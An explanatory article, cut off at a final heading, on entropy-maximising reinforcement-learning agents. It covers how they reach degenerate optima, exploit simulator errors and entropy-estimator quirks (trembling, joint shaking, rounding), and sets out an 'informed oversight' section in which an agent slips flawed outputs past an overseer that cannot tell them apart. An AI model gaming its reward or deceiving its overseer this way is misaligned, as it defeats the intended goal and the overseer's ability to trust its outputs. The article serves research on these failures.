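# How entropy-maximising agents exploit numerical artefacts and find degenerate solutions

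## What entropy-maximising agents are and how their solutions can be degenerate

An entropy-maximising agent is a program that learns to make its actions, the situations it gets into or its possible futures as varied as it can. Variety is measured by entropy, a quantity from information theory. Researchers build such agents to explore unfamiliar environments, make learned controllers more robust, and study how agents behave without a set task. A recurring weakness is that an agent can achieve high measured entropy without producing any useful variety.

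### Agents, policies and simulators

These agents belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some *state*, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints or a game character's place on the map. It takes an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and usually a *reward*, a number the agent is trained to make large. The agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, a rule that is often a neural network. A policy can be random, for instance going left 70% of the time and right 30%. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

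Because real robots are slow and break easily, much training happens in a *simulator*, a program that computes the next state from the current state and the action. A physics simulator advances time in small steps, rounds its numbers and solves its equations approximately, so its world doesn't exactly match the intended one.

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) distinguishes two sources of reward. An expert writes an *extrinsic reward*, such as the score in a game, for a particular task. An *intrinsic reward*, such as how new a state is to the agent, comes from the agent's own experience. Many systems use a weighted sum of the two, and either weight can be zero. An agent with no extrinsic reward has no task and may pursue only entropy.

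### Entropy and mutual information

*Shannon entropy* measures how spread out a distribution over separate outcomes is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p ln p, where the natural logarithm gives a value in nats. If an agent in a four-room house is always in the same room, then p = 1 for that room and the entropy is 0 nats. If it spends a quarter of its time in each room, the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39 nats, the maximum for four outcomes. Spending 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others gives 0.94 nats. The formula contains only probabilities, so the results would be the same if the rooms were four marks on the floor a centimetre apart.

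*Differential entropy* is the version for continuous quantities such as position, with an integral over a probability density in place of the sum. Unlike the sum, it can be negative and depends on the unit of measurement. For a position spread evenly over a length L, it equals ln L, so in metres a one-metre stretch gives 0 nats and a half-metre stretch gives −0.69. Measuring the same one-metre stretch in centimetres gives ln 100 = 4.61 nats. Some authors, such as Aubret and colleagues, call the integral Shannon entropy.

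*Mutual information* is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, two on each side of the house, and a sensor shows only whether the agent is on the left or the right. The sensor reading reduces uncertainty about the room from 1.39 to 0.69 nats, so it carries 0.69 nats of information. A broken sensor that gives random readings carries no information about the room.

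### The families of objective

Designers of these agents disagree about what should vary, and the choice matters more than the shared word "entropy" suggests.

The mildest option keeps the task and adds a bonus for *action entropy*, the entropy of the policy's choice of action in a given state. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, train agents to maximise the expected sum of r + αH(π(·|s)), where r is the task reward, π(·|s) is the policy's distribution over actions in state s, and α, the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. With four actions and α = 0.1, a policy that acts completely at random receives an extra 0.139 per step. As α goes to zero, the objective reduces to the ordinary task objective. Haarnoja and colleagues argue that the bonus makes the agent explore more widely while still abandoning clearly unpromising actions, and lets it keep several near-equal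 solutions instead of settling early on one. They also note that earlier work had found such policies robust to errors in the model. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes the entropy term as a more principled replacement for an older heuristic, taking a purely random action some small fraction of the time.

*State-visitation entropy* is the entropy of the distribution of states that the agent visits. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) propose that an agent with no reward signal can usefully learn to visit states as evenly as possible. The policy π induces a distribution d over states, averaged over time and over runs, and the agent maximises −E[ln d(s)]. This rewards the agent more for being in states it rarely visits, because −ln d(s) is larger there.

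Random actions are a poor way to achieve this. In a long corridor, a policy that steps left or right with equal probability has the highest possible action entropy, 0.69 nats per step, but after 100 steps it is typically only about 10 cells from its start. A policy that always walks right has zero action entropy but passes through 100 cells, so its state-visitation entropy is about ln 100 = 4.61 nats.

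*Path entropy* is the entropy of the distribution of whole future trajectories from a given state. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose maximising it as an explanation for why animals roam and play without any evident reward. At each step, their agent receives α times the entropy of its action plus β times the entropy of the next state given that action, discounted by a factor of γ per step. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, a state from which four actions stay open forever has a value of ln 4/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 13.9 nats, while a dead end with a single action has a value of zero. The agent therefore avoids dead ends, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that this amounts to an implicit survival instinct.

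They tested it in a simulated arena of four rooms with a little food in each. The path-entropy agent stored energy, reached all four rooms, and headed almost deterministically for food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed mostly near one food source, while a random walker starved before exploring much of the arena. A related earlier idea is Wissner-Gross and Freer's causal entropic force, which *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes as driving a system towards states with more available future paths.

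*A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2023) combines task reward, action entropy and state-visitation entropy in a single expression, r(s,a) − α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s), where p(s) is how often the policy visits state s. Here β multiplies long-run state-visitation entropy, whereas in the other paper's path-entropy formula it multiplies the unpredictability of the next state once the agent has chosen its action. In a deterministic environment that unpredictability is zero everywhere, but an agent can still raise its state-visitation entropy by moving between states.

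Other objectives use mutual information. *Empowerment* (2013) defines empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions could carry to its later sensor readings. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) studies skill discovery, which trains one policy to perform many distinguishable behaviours without a task reward.

### Degenerate solutions, numerical artefacts and overfitting

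A *degenerate solution* is a policy that scores highly on the objective without the varied behaviour that the objective was meant to produce. It can arise without any error. In the four-room house, an agent could pick a room at random at the start of each run, walk there and stand still. Over many runs it spends a quarter of its time in each room, so its state-visitation entropy is 1.39 nats, the maximum, if we ignore the short walk. In any single run, though, it does nothing after the walk. The definition allows this because it averages over runs, and the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues in fact returns a mixture of policies, draws one at the start of a run and follows it to the end. Whether this counts as degenerate depends on the purpose. It may suit someone who wants data pooled from thousands of runs, but not someone who wants a robot to patrol the house.

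Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that such behaviour can be the exact optimum. Each of their small environments contains an unknown fact and an action that reveals it. In one with three states, every policy that maximises state-visitation entropy moves to a random, uninformative state and stays there. In another with five states, the policy that maximises path entropy among those that look only at the current state reveals the fact in one run out of three. The proofs involve no simulator error, estimation or imperfect training. Viteri and colleagues built these environments to expose the problem, so the results show that the objectives can have such optima, but not how often this happens in practice.

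Skill-discovery agents can also find degenerate solutions. *CIC* (2022) describes an agent with four skills on a 10 × 10 grid that maximises the mutual information between skill and trajectory by assigning each skill to a different neighbouring cell, so it explores only four of the 100 cells.

A *numerical artefact* is a feature of the computed result that comes from rounding, time steps, solvers or estimators and is absent from the system modelled. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a well-known case in which a simulator of swimming creatures used the Euler method, which advances motion by assuming that speeds and forces stay constant during each time step. This worked for ordinary movement, but errors accumulated when movement was fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which gave them free energy and propelled them through the water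 at unrealistic speeds. Evolution selected these creatures for success at a task, so the case is not direct evidence about entropy maximisation, but it does show that a search process can find and use a numerical error that its designers had not noticed.

The integration error comes from the simulator, so the same twitch should also work in new runs with different starting positions and random numbers. Exposing the artefact would require changing the time step or solver, or testing the agent in a real pool of water.

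A policy overfits, or fails to generalise, when it depends on details of the particular conditions in which it trained. This can happen even in a perfectly accurate simulator. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained a task-reward agent with memory on 128 mazes, hiding the walls and the goal from it. The agent solved 85% of those mazes but did about as well as random play on new ones. It probably bumped around until it recognised which maze it was in, then replayed a memorised route.

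The usual measure of overfitting is the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a policy's score on its training conditions and its score on new ones. In the standard maze game, with 200 training levels, Zisselman and colleagues found a gap of 38.8% for agents trained on the task reward and 1.7% for agents trained on state-visitation entropy. The gap was also smaller for the entropy-trained agents in two other games. On this evidence, entropy-maximising agents may well overfit less than agents trained on a task reward. But a small gap does not show that a policy behaves well, because both scores measure the same objective. The agent that picks a room and stands still would score just as well in a new house, so its gap would be zero.

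### Why the failures are hard to notice

When a task-trained agent fails, the outcome often shows it, as when a robot never reaches the door. A pure entropy-maximiser has no such outcome, and judging it by a task's goal can mislead. In Zisselman and colleagues' maze experiments, the entropy-trained policy visited every reachable cell but avoided the goal, because reaching it would have ended the run and the intrinsic reward. The policy's exploration was close to ideal even though it failed the game completely. The researchers could tell that its scores were near the optimum because they compared them with those of a hand-designed explorer that follows the wall, but few environments come with such a reference policy.

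*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) reports that task reward has a correlation of 0.54 with the entropy of an agent's inputs and 0.41 with empowerment. Input entropy therefore accounts for only about 29% of the variation in task reward (0.54² ≈ 0.29), which is far too little for task reward to serve as a check on any individual policy.

The reward is also circular. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, note that the state distribution depends on the policy, so every improvement to the policy requires a new estimate of the distribution that defines the reward. In most set-ups, the same estimate also produces the curve that the researcher watches during training, so the curve can rise even if the estimate is wrong.

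Even a correctly measured rise in entropy may accompany worse output. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), which follows language-model agents through reinforcement learning, finds that surges in policy entropy coincide with surges in duplicated sentences, so the text became more repetitive while the distribution over possible outputs broadened.

### Where an entropy score can go wrong

False variety can enter at several points between an agent's behaviour and its final score. It makes sense to check these points from earliest to latest, because an undetected fault at one will look like success at all the later ones.

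A program that measures entropy rarely has the true distribution of states and has to estimate it from a finite sample. Zisselman and colleagues, for instance, reward the logarithm of the distance between the current screen image and one of its nearest neighbours among earlier images in the run. Anything that increases this distance raises the reward, even if the agent has gone nowhere new.

The simulator's time steps or solver can also generate states that the real system could never reach, and even a perfect estimator will count them as variety.

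Noise is a separate matter, since an accurate simulator may contain real randomness that the agent cannot control. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built a room where every action led to a random neighbouring position. They found that the agent was more attracted to this room when it put more weight on next-state entropy.

The next thing to check is the objective itself. The agent that picks a room and stands still passes every earlier check, and so does an agent whose bonus for random actions outweighs its reward for the task.

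Finally, an agent trains on a limited sample of levels, starting positions and seeds (a *seed* is the number that fixes a program's random draws, so that a run can be repeated exactly). Its behaviour may be varied, accurately measured and physically sound on all of them and still collapse on one it hasn't trained on.

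## How entropy is estimated and how the estimate can be exploited

A training program estimates state-visitation entropy from a finite list of visited states, usually by counting visits to cells of the state space, measuring distances between visited states, or fitting a model of their probability density. A policy can raise any of these estimates without going anywhere new, though the method depends on the estimator.

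### Counting visits to cells

The simplest estimator divides the state space into cells and counts how many recorded states fall into each. It then applies Shannon's formula to the cells' shares of the visits to estimate the entropy. For training, the program converts the counts into a reward for each step. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) gives two common versions. In the first, the reward is β/√n for a cell the agent has visited n times, so with β = 1 it is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In the second, the reward is 1 for the first visit to a cell and 0 afterwards.

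The result depends heavily on the size of the cells. Suppose two robots in a 10-metre corridor each supply 1,000 evenly spaced position readings. One walks the whole corridor, while the other trembles within a single centimetre. Their estimated entropies, in nats, are:

| Cell size | Walking robot | Trembling robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.30 | 0 |
| 1 cm | 6.91 | 0 |
| 1 mm | 6.91 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 mm | 6.91 | 6.91 |

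With the smallest cells, every reading has a cell to itself, so each occupied cell has a share of 1/1,000 and the entropy is ln 1,000 = 6.91. No set of 1,000 readings can score higher, because they can occupy at most 1,000 cells and entropy is greatest when the shares are equal. Once the cells are small enough, every policy that keeps moving reaches this maximum, and the score no longer distinguishes travelling along the corridor from trembling in place. More data helps only slowly, since a million readings raise the maximum to just 13.8.

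Extra coordinates cause the same problem even with coarse cells. If a robot's state has 29 coordinates, cutting each in half produces 2²⁹, or about 537 million, cells. Aubret and colleagues point out that in a continuous space an agent never really returns to the same state. One fix they describe is to compress each state with a neural network and then hash the result, assigning it to one of a limited number of cells. The agent can then revisit cells, but which states count as the same depends on the network.

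### Measuring distances to neighbours

Many recent agents avoid cells and use distances instead. Where the agent has spent a lot of time, each recorded state has close neighbours, and where it has spent little time the neighbours are far away. For each of the N recorded states, the program finds the distance R to the k-th nearest other state, where k is a small number such as 3. In a space with m coordinates, a ball of radius R has volume V = R^m π^(m/2)/Γ(m/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function. That is 2R on a line and πR² in a plane. The ball contains about k of the N states, so the local density is roughly k/(NV). Averaging minus the logarithm of that density, and adding a correction, gives the estimate:

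H ≈ (1/N) Σ ln(NV/k) + ln k − Ψ(k)

Here Ψ is the digamma function. The correction ln k − Ψ(k) is 0.577 for k = 1 and shrinks as k grows.

Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, train policies on a version of this full formula. Most others simplify it by dropping the terms that contain only N, k and m, which are fixed and therefore the same for every policy. This leaves m ln R, and dropping the factor m leaves a reward of ln R for each state. Zisselman and colleagues use this plain logarithm, whereas Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, use ln(R + 1). Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, also add 1 inside the logarithm but average over all k neighbours, because they found this more stable than using only the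 k-th.

The full formula converges on the true entropy as the sample grows if the samples are independent. States along a trajectory are not independent, and a policy can exploit that. With k = 1 and 1,000 positions scattered at random over 10 metres, the formula gives about 2.30, which is correct (ln 10). If the robot instead moves at constant speed, so that its positions are exactly 1 cm apart, each ball has a "volume" of 0.02 and the estimate becomes ln(1,000 × 0.02) + 0.577 = 3.57. The robot has covered the same corridor, but the regular spacing has raised the estimate by 1.27 nats. With random positions, the corridor would have to be three and a half times as long to produce the same increase.

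An agent can also exploit the choice of k. With k = 3, it can record three samples at every stop, and the third-nearest neighbour of each one will still be at a different stop, so pausing doesn't lower the entropy estimate. Mutti and colleagues set k to 50 for GridWorld, a simple map of four connected rooms. This would allow pauses of 50 samples, although they found their results barely sensitive to k. Liu and Abbeel average over the neighbours, which makes pausing less rewarding because the near-zero distances lower the mean.

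### Why shaking can pay more than exploring

Distance-based estimators approximate differential entropy, and differential entropy rises whenever a policy widens the range of any coordinate. The size of the gain follows from a short derivation. Let X be a continuous quantity with density f, and multiply it by a constant a. The same probability now covers an interval |a| times as wide, so the density of aX at a point y is f(y/a)/|a|. Averaging minus its logarithm gives:

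h(aX) = −E[ln(f(X)/|a|)] = −E[ln f(X)] + ln|a| = h(X) + ln|a|

If all m coordinates grow by the same factor, the gain is m ln|a|.

Suppose a robot's state consists of the room it is in and the speed of one arm joint, and that the two vary independently, so their entropies add. Visiting ten rooms equally often instead of staying in one adds ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Staying in one room and shaking the arm, so that the joint's speeds spread over a range a hundred times wider, adds ln 100 = 4.61 nats, twice as much. The robot would have to visit 100 rooms to gain as much by exploring, and shaking is far quicker to learn. Shaking eight joints independently adds 36.8 nats, equivalent to visiting 10¹⁶ rooms.

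The exact entropy is higher because the joint speeds are more varied, so this is not an estimation error. The designer wanted variety in location, but the formula weights variety in every coordinate equally.

The choice of units can also change which policy a distance-based reward favours. Under the exact formula, a change of units shifts every policy's entropy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, two states might be 5 metres apart with equal joint speeds, while two others are in the same place with joint speeds that differ by 20 radians per second. A reward of ln(1 + distance) is 1.79 for the first pair and 3.04 for the second, so the agent earns more by shaking than by exploring. If the designer records positions in centimetres, the reward for the first pair rises to 6.22, and the agent earns more by exploring.

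### Rounding and the constant inside the logarithm

A plain logarithm magnifies differences that are far too small to matter. Because of rounding, the recorded positions of a simulated robot at rest may differ by perhaps 10⁻¹² metres, and the natural logarithm of that distance is −27.6. If the robot trembles by a micrometre (10⁻⁶ metres), the logarithm rises to −13.8. The robot earns 13.8 nats per coordinate for this invisible tremor, as much as it would earn by going from a micrometre to a full metre.

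Rounding can also make some places more rewarding than others. Single precision, a common storage format, keeps about seven significant digits, so it stores large numbers more coarsely. Between 1 and 2 metres from the origin, two different stored positions must be at least 0.12 micrometres apart. Between 64 and 128 metres, the minimum is 64 times larger, so a flicker in the last digit yields ln 64 = 4.16 nats more there.

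When two states are identical, the distance between them is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Liu and Abbeel add their constant to avoid this, but its size also determines how much reward an agent can gain from a tiny change in state. Increasing the distance between two nearly identical states from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ adds 13.8 nats with no constant, 6.91 with a constant of 10⁻⁹, 0.69 with 10⁻⁶, and only 0.000001 with a constant of 1. The constant acts as a soft threshold below which differences hardly count. Similarly, one programmer gave an agent playing Pokémon a novelty reward only if a minimum number of pixels had changed.

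The constant also means that fine movements earn little, even when they are useful. With a constant of 1 and distances in metres, doubling the spacing between states from 1 to 2 centimetres adds 0.01 nats instead of 0.69. For spacings well below 1, the reward is no longer a true entropy estimate. The protection also depends on the units, because a micrometre recorded as 1,000 nanometres earns 6.91 nats despite the constant.

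Small differences in the formula can also change the reward. Liu and Abbeel's published formula raises each distance to the power m, the number of coordinates, before averaging, whereas Aubret and colleagues give the same reward without the power. With the 15 coordinates that Liu and Abbeel use, a distance of 0.5 to every neighbour gives a reward of 0.00003 nats with the power and 0.41 nats without it.

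### Learned density models

The remaining approach is to train a model on the visited states to estimate the probability density ρ(s) of a state s. The agent receives −ln ρ(s) as its reward. This requires neither cells nor neighbour distances, but the reward is only as accurate as the model's estimate.

Many of these models are variational autoencoders, networks that compress a state and then reconstruct it. They don't give ln ρ(s) exactly, so the usual substitute for −ln ρ(s) is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the compressed code. This sum is an upper bound on −ln ρ(s) and can be loose, so a state that the network reconstructs badly may earn a high reward even if the agent visits it all the time.

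A model can also be too simple to distinguish even coverage of the states from visits to only a few. In one of their agents, Creus Castanyer and colleagues use a Gaussian, or bell curve, described only by the mean and variance of the visited states. In one dimension, the average reward over the data used to fit the Gaussian is ½ ln(2πeσ²), where σ is the standard deviation, whatever the shape of the data. If a robot evenly covers a track that runs from −1 to 1, σ is 0.577 and the average reward is 0.87. If it jumps back and forth between the two ends, σ is 1 and the average reward is 1.42. Jumping earns more reward even though the robot visits only two places, because a Gaussian cannot represent the gap between them.

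Density models can also replace visit counts. Aubret and colleagues describe the *pseudo-count*, ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), where ρ is the probability the model assigns to a state before learning from a new visit to it and ρ′ is the probability afterwards. If a state accounts for 1 visit in 100, and then for 2 in 101, the formula returns exactly 1, the earlier count. With a neural network, however, the probability may barely change or even fall after a visit, which makes the pseudo-count huge or negative. The method therefore needs a strong model and an update after every visit.

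All these rewards change as training proceeds. If a program refits its density model only to recent states, an agent can alternate between two rooms and keep earning high rewards, because each room's reward has risen again by the time the agent returns. Creus Castanyer and colleagues treat the changing reward as an obstacle to learning, and report better exploration when they add the counts, or the Gaussian's mean and variance, to what the agent observes. This helps the agent optimise the reward it is given, but it can't correct a reward that comes from an unsuitable model.

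### The informed-oversight proposal

The limits of density models have also come up in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer that rewards another agent for its outputs, to encourage that agent to do its best by the overseer's standards. This can be difficult even when the overseer is more capable than the agent, since some bad outputs may look as good as the good ones.

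The post *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* suggests a partial solution. An agent that only maximises the overseer's score f(y) can choose any top-scoring output y, including a bad one. The post instead has the agent choose a probability distribution P over outputs, and rewards it for spreading probability across them. In standard notation, the agent maximises E[f(y) + λ ln Q(y)] + λH(P), where H is entropy, Q is a reference distribution, and λ sets how strongly P is pulled towards Q. The only optimal P has P(y) proportional to Q(y)e^(f(y)/λ).

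Suppose ten outputs share the top score, Q treats them alike, and one has a hidden flaw. At the optimum, the agent picks the flawed output no more often than any of the other nine. An agent that always picked it would score λ ln 10, or about 2.30λ, below the optimum. However, according to the post, a bad strategy might still come close to the optimum, and there may be no single λ that works, because λ must be low enough to reward good performance and high enough to isolate one solution.

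A reply to the post raises the more basic difficulty of measuring entropy during training. The obvious method is to train a density model on the agent's outputs and reward the agent with −ln of the estimated probability. But if the overseer can't distinguish the flawed output from the other nine, the density model probably can't either, and it would treat all ten as a single output with probability 1. The estimated entropy would then be zero whether the agent varied its choices or always produced the flawed output, and the penalty of 2.30λ would vanish. This objection seems right for any density model that is no better than the overseer at distinguishing outputs.

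According to the same reply, even the exact optimum may be bad. Good plans may be tightly constrained, while plans with a subtle bug in one step can vary freely in all the others. If 990 of 1,000 top-scoring plans are flawed and Q does not distinguish between them, then even if an agent spreads its choices perfectly, 99% of the top-scoring plans it picks will be flawed. The post's author agreed and said the designer would also have to make sure the resulting distribution was desirable.

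The author then proposed doing without a learned density model. The agent would write its output one bit at a time and state the probability of each bit before a random draw fixed it. The program could then multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole output. For a string of 20 fair bits, −ln of that probability is 13.9 nats.

More complex agents make random choices partway through a computation, and several internal routes may lead to the same output. To keep track of the probabilities, the program has to retain leftover bits, called "garbage" in the discussion. An agent could inflate its entropy by producing random garbage without changing its output. The author proposed a penalty for every garbage bit, so that extra random bits would bring no net gain, but conceded that this fails for one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their garbage has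 less entropy than its length, so the penalty is larger than the entropy the garbage adds. The exchange is theoretical, and neither side presented experiments.

### How coordinates and encoders have shaped behaviour

Experimenters with simulated bodies must choose which coordinates count towards entropy. Mutti and colleagues give their policies the full state but compute entropy over only some of its coordinates. For Ant, a four-legged robot, they use 7 of 29, covering position and the orientation of the torso. They use 24 of 47 for a humanoid and 24 of 63 for a robotic hand. With these choices, the Ant agent learned to jump, rotate and move around, and the humanoid learned to crawl and stand up.

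They left out velocities because the readings were unstable and spiky, which could do harm without normalisation, and because raising the entropy of some coordinates can lower the entropy of others. This closely matches the shaking problem, although they offer it as a reason for their design and not as an experimental result. For a task that required Ant to travel far from its start, they narrowed the selection to its x and y position. Policies trained on the seven coordinates also learned such tasks well, but more slowly.

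Mutti and colleagues also checked their policies with an estimator not used in training, which counted visits to cells on a two-dimensional grid. Entropy was 3.67 nats for Ant, against 1.86 for a random policy, and 1.92 for the humanoid, against 0.84. Ant's gain of 1.81 nats is equivalent to spreading visits evenly over about six times as many cells, so the improvement was not limited to the distance-based estimate. A trembling robot would have had low entropy on this measure unless the cells were very small.

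When the agent receives images instead of hand-picked coordinates, a network called an encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the program measures distances between those lists. Seo and colleagues compared several encoders on simulated walking and running tasks, with the entropy reward added to the task reward. One had random weights that never changed. Two others kept learning during training, one by telling images apart (contrastive learning) and one by predicting the action that connects two states. A fourth was already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Agents with the fixed random encoder learned the tasks from less experience than agents with any of the others.

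That is the most direct evidence here that the encoder itself matters, though it comes from learning curves averaged over five runs and measures task success, not the variety of states visited. Seo and colleagues also report a score of 601.6 on a sparse-reward version of a running task, which the same learning algorithm failed to solve without the entropy bonus. This result shows the value of the bonus but provides little evidence about the choice of encoder.

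Liu and Abbeel first trained agents for 5 million steps without task reward. A count-based bonus gave no advantage over learning the later tasks from scratch, but a bonus based on distances in a learned 15-coordinate space gave a large advantage. They suspect that pixel-level density was too hard to model. Because their agent changed both the estimator and the coordinates, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

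Aubret and colleagues list results for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are very rare. A method that hashes compressed states scored 75 after 50 million steps, while one based on pseudo-counts scored 3,459 after 100 million. The methods also differ in ways other than how they count, which may explain some of the gap.

The choice of distance measure doesn't always matter much. Zisselman and colleagues shrink each game image to 21 × 21 pixels before measuring distance. They tried both Euclidean distance and L0, which counts how many values differ and ignores by how much. In principle, L0 can reward a faint flicker as much as a large change, but the two measures performed similarly in their games.

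### Remedies and what they cost

Bounding the coordinates limits how much any one of them can contribute. Liu and Abbeel's encoder uses tanh to keep every output between −1 and 1, so with 15 outputs no two states can be more than 2√15 = 7.75 apart. A designer can similarly bound joint speeds by dividing them by a maximum and cutting off anything beyond it. The bound limits the gain from shaking but doesn't remove it, because spreading a coordinate from 1% of its permitted range to all of it still adds 4.61 nats. Bounding also erases most of the difference between large inputs. For example, tanh maps 3 and 6 to 0.995 and 0.99999.

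Dividing each coordinate by its current standard deviation would cancel the gain from widening its distribution, but it would also cancel the gain for a robot that extended its range from one metre to a hundred.

When an encoder keeps learning, the distance between the same two states can grow during training, so the reward can rise even though the agent's behaviour stays the same. Seo and colleagues prevent this by keeping the encoder fixed. This also saves computation, because the program encodes each state only once, stores the result and can compare new states with the entire memory.

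A fixed encoder, however, can't improve. If its random weights happen to give two importantly different scenes almost the same code, the agent will get almost no reward for telling them apart, however long it trains. Hand-picked coordinates require someone to know in advance which kinds of variety are worth having. Even well-chosen coordinates can mislead. Aubret and colleagues note that states with similar coordinates may not be neighbours in the environment, as with two points on either side of a thin wall. A metric that accounts for the wall usually has to be learned, which reintroduces the drift.

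Measuring entropy at several resolutions exposes a tremor. In the corridor example, the trembling robot matches the walking one with cells of 0.01 mm but scores zero with cells of 1 cm or 1 m. A reward that also requires variety at the coarse scales would not reward the tremor. Such a reward needs several sets of counts, and the finer ones need far more samples before the ceiling stops hiding differences. Each extra estimate also adds sampling noise, and training tends to favour policies whose estimates happened to come out high. The designer still has to choose the scales. A metre is sensible for a robot that should explore a building, but it would not reward a robotic hand for moving its fingers.

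## How the time step can create or remove a path-entropy effect

A simulator stores a trajectory as a list of states, one per time step, so path entropy depends on the length of the time step as well as on cells and units. Halving the time step doubles the number of states, and for continuous quantities this changes the entropy even if the motion stays the same. The best-known proposal for a path-entropy agent drew this objection in the year it appeared.

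### Causal entropic forces

In physics, an entropic force pushes a system towards conditions that can come about in more ways. A stretched rubber band contracts partly because its molecules have many more tangled arrangements than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, applied this idea to future paths instead of present arrangements. Their force is

F = T ∇S(x, τ)

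where S(x, τ) is the path entropy from state x over a duration τ, ∇ is the gradient, and the "causal path temperature" T sets the strength. If path entropy rises by 0.5 nats for each metre to the right and T is 4, the force is 2 units to the right. The system doesn't learn a policy. The force acts on it directly, as gravity would.

To make the paths random, Wissner-Gross and Freer give the forced parts of the system a random Gaussian push, hold it constant for a short interval ε, then draw a new one. The system evolves deterministically between draws. Under these assumptions, the force is an average of the possible first pushes, each weighted by −p ln p for the paths that follow it, where p is a path's probability. The system should therefore move in the direction of pushes that lead to diverse futures.

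They simulated four systems:

- A particle in a box moved to the centre.
- A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and kept it upright, although the force acted only on the cart.
- A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc inside. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare this to tool use by animals.
- Two discs in separate compartments lined up and pulled both ends of a string together, which brought an object within reach of both. They compare this to social cooperation.

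These behaviours appeared when the horizon τ was long enough and the force was strong enough relative to the system's own energies. For the pole, τ had to exceed the time it takes to swing through a half-circle. Wissner-Gross and Freer also say that the force vanishes when the dynamics are the same everywhere in space, when τ goes to zero, or when the system and its environment are deterministic.

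A commenter in the forum discussion *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* argued that a program maximising almost any quantity will solve some problems, and that the discs were "tools" only because someone labelled them that way after the simulation had run. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) mainly claimed to have published the central relations a decade earlier. Neither objection shows that the calculation is wrong.

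### Kappen's derivation

In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) argues that the force should be zero in all four examples. He starts with a general system whose next state is the present state plus a systematic change f(x)dt and Gaussian noise. The function f includes gravity, friction, springs and every other predictable influence. In one dimension, the noise has variance ν dt.

Each step depends only on the current state, so the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the path entropy becomes a sum of per-step entropies:

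S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + E[s₁(x₁)] + E[s₂(x₂)] + …

Here each average is over the states that the system might have reached by that time. Since the noise is Gaussian, each term is

s = ½ ln(2πe ν dt)

The entropy s does not depend on f, because f moves the centre of the bell curve without changing its width. If ν is the same in every state, then s is constant, and the path entropy is the number of steps times s wherever the system starts. Its gradient is therefore zero, and so is the force.

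With ν = 1 and a horizon of one second, the numbers in nats are:

| Time step (s) | Steps | Entropy per step | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.88 | −88 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | −2.03 | −2,035 |

Paths have exactly the same entropy from every starting position, whether the pole is upright or hanging, so an agent that maximises path entropy has no reason to swing it up. Shrinking the time step doesn't help, because the total entropy then tends to minus infinity.

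The formula in the 2013 paper gives the same result if no wall removes any paths. A push to the left is as likely as an equal push to the right, and the paths that follow them have matching probabilities, so the two pushes receive equal weight and cancel.

### Entropy relative to a reference process

Kappen suggests that a relative entropy could avoid the divergence. It compares the system's paths with those of a reference process that has the same noise but a different systematic change, g. In one dimension it is

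K(x₀) = ½ E[∫ (f − g)²/ν dt]

The ln(dt) term appears in both path probabilities, so it cancels. For example, if f and g differ by a constant 2 and ν = 1, each step contributes 2² × dt/2 nats, which adds up to 2 nats over one second whatever the time step.

K can depend on the starting state. Suppose f(x) = −x, which pulls the system towards zero, and the reference has no pull (g = 0). Over one second, K is 0.14 nats for a start at x = 0 and 2.09 nats for a start at x = 3, so the gradient of K could act as a force. But if the reference is the system's own dynamics, K is zero everywhere. Kappen objects that the 2013 paper specifies no reference, so its continuous-time description is incomplete. He also notes that K has the form of a control cost, a penalty on the effort of steering, and is smallest when there is no steering.

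### Walls and unobserved variables

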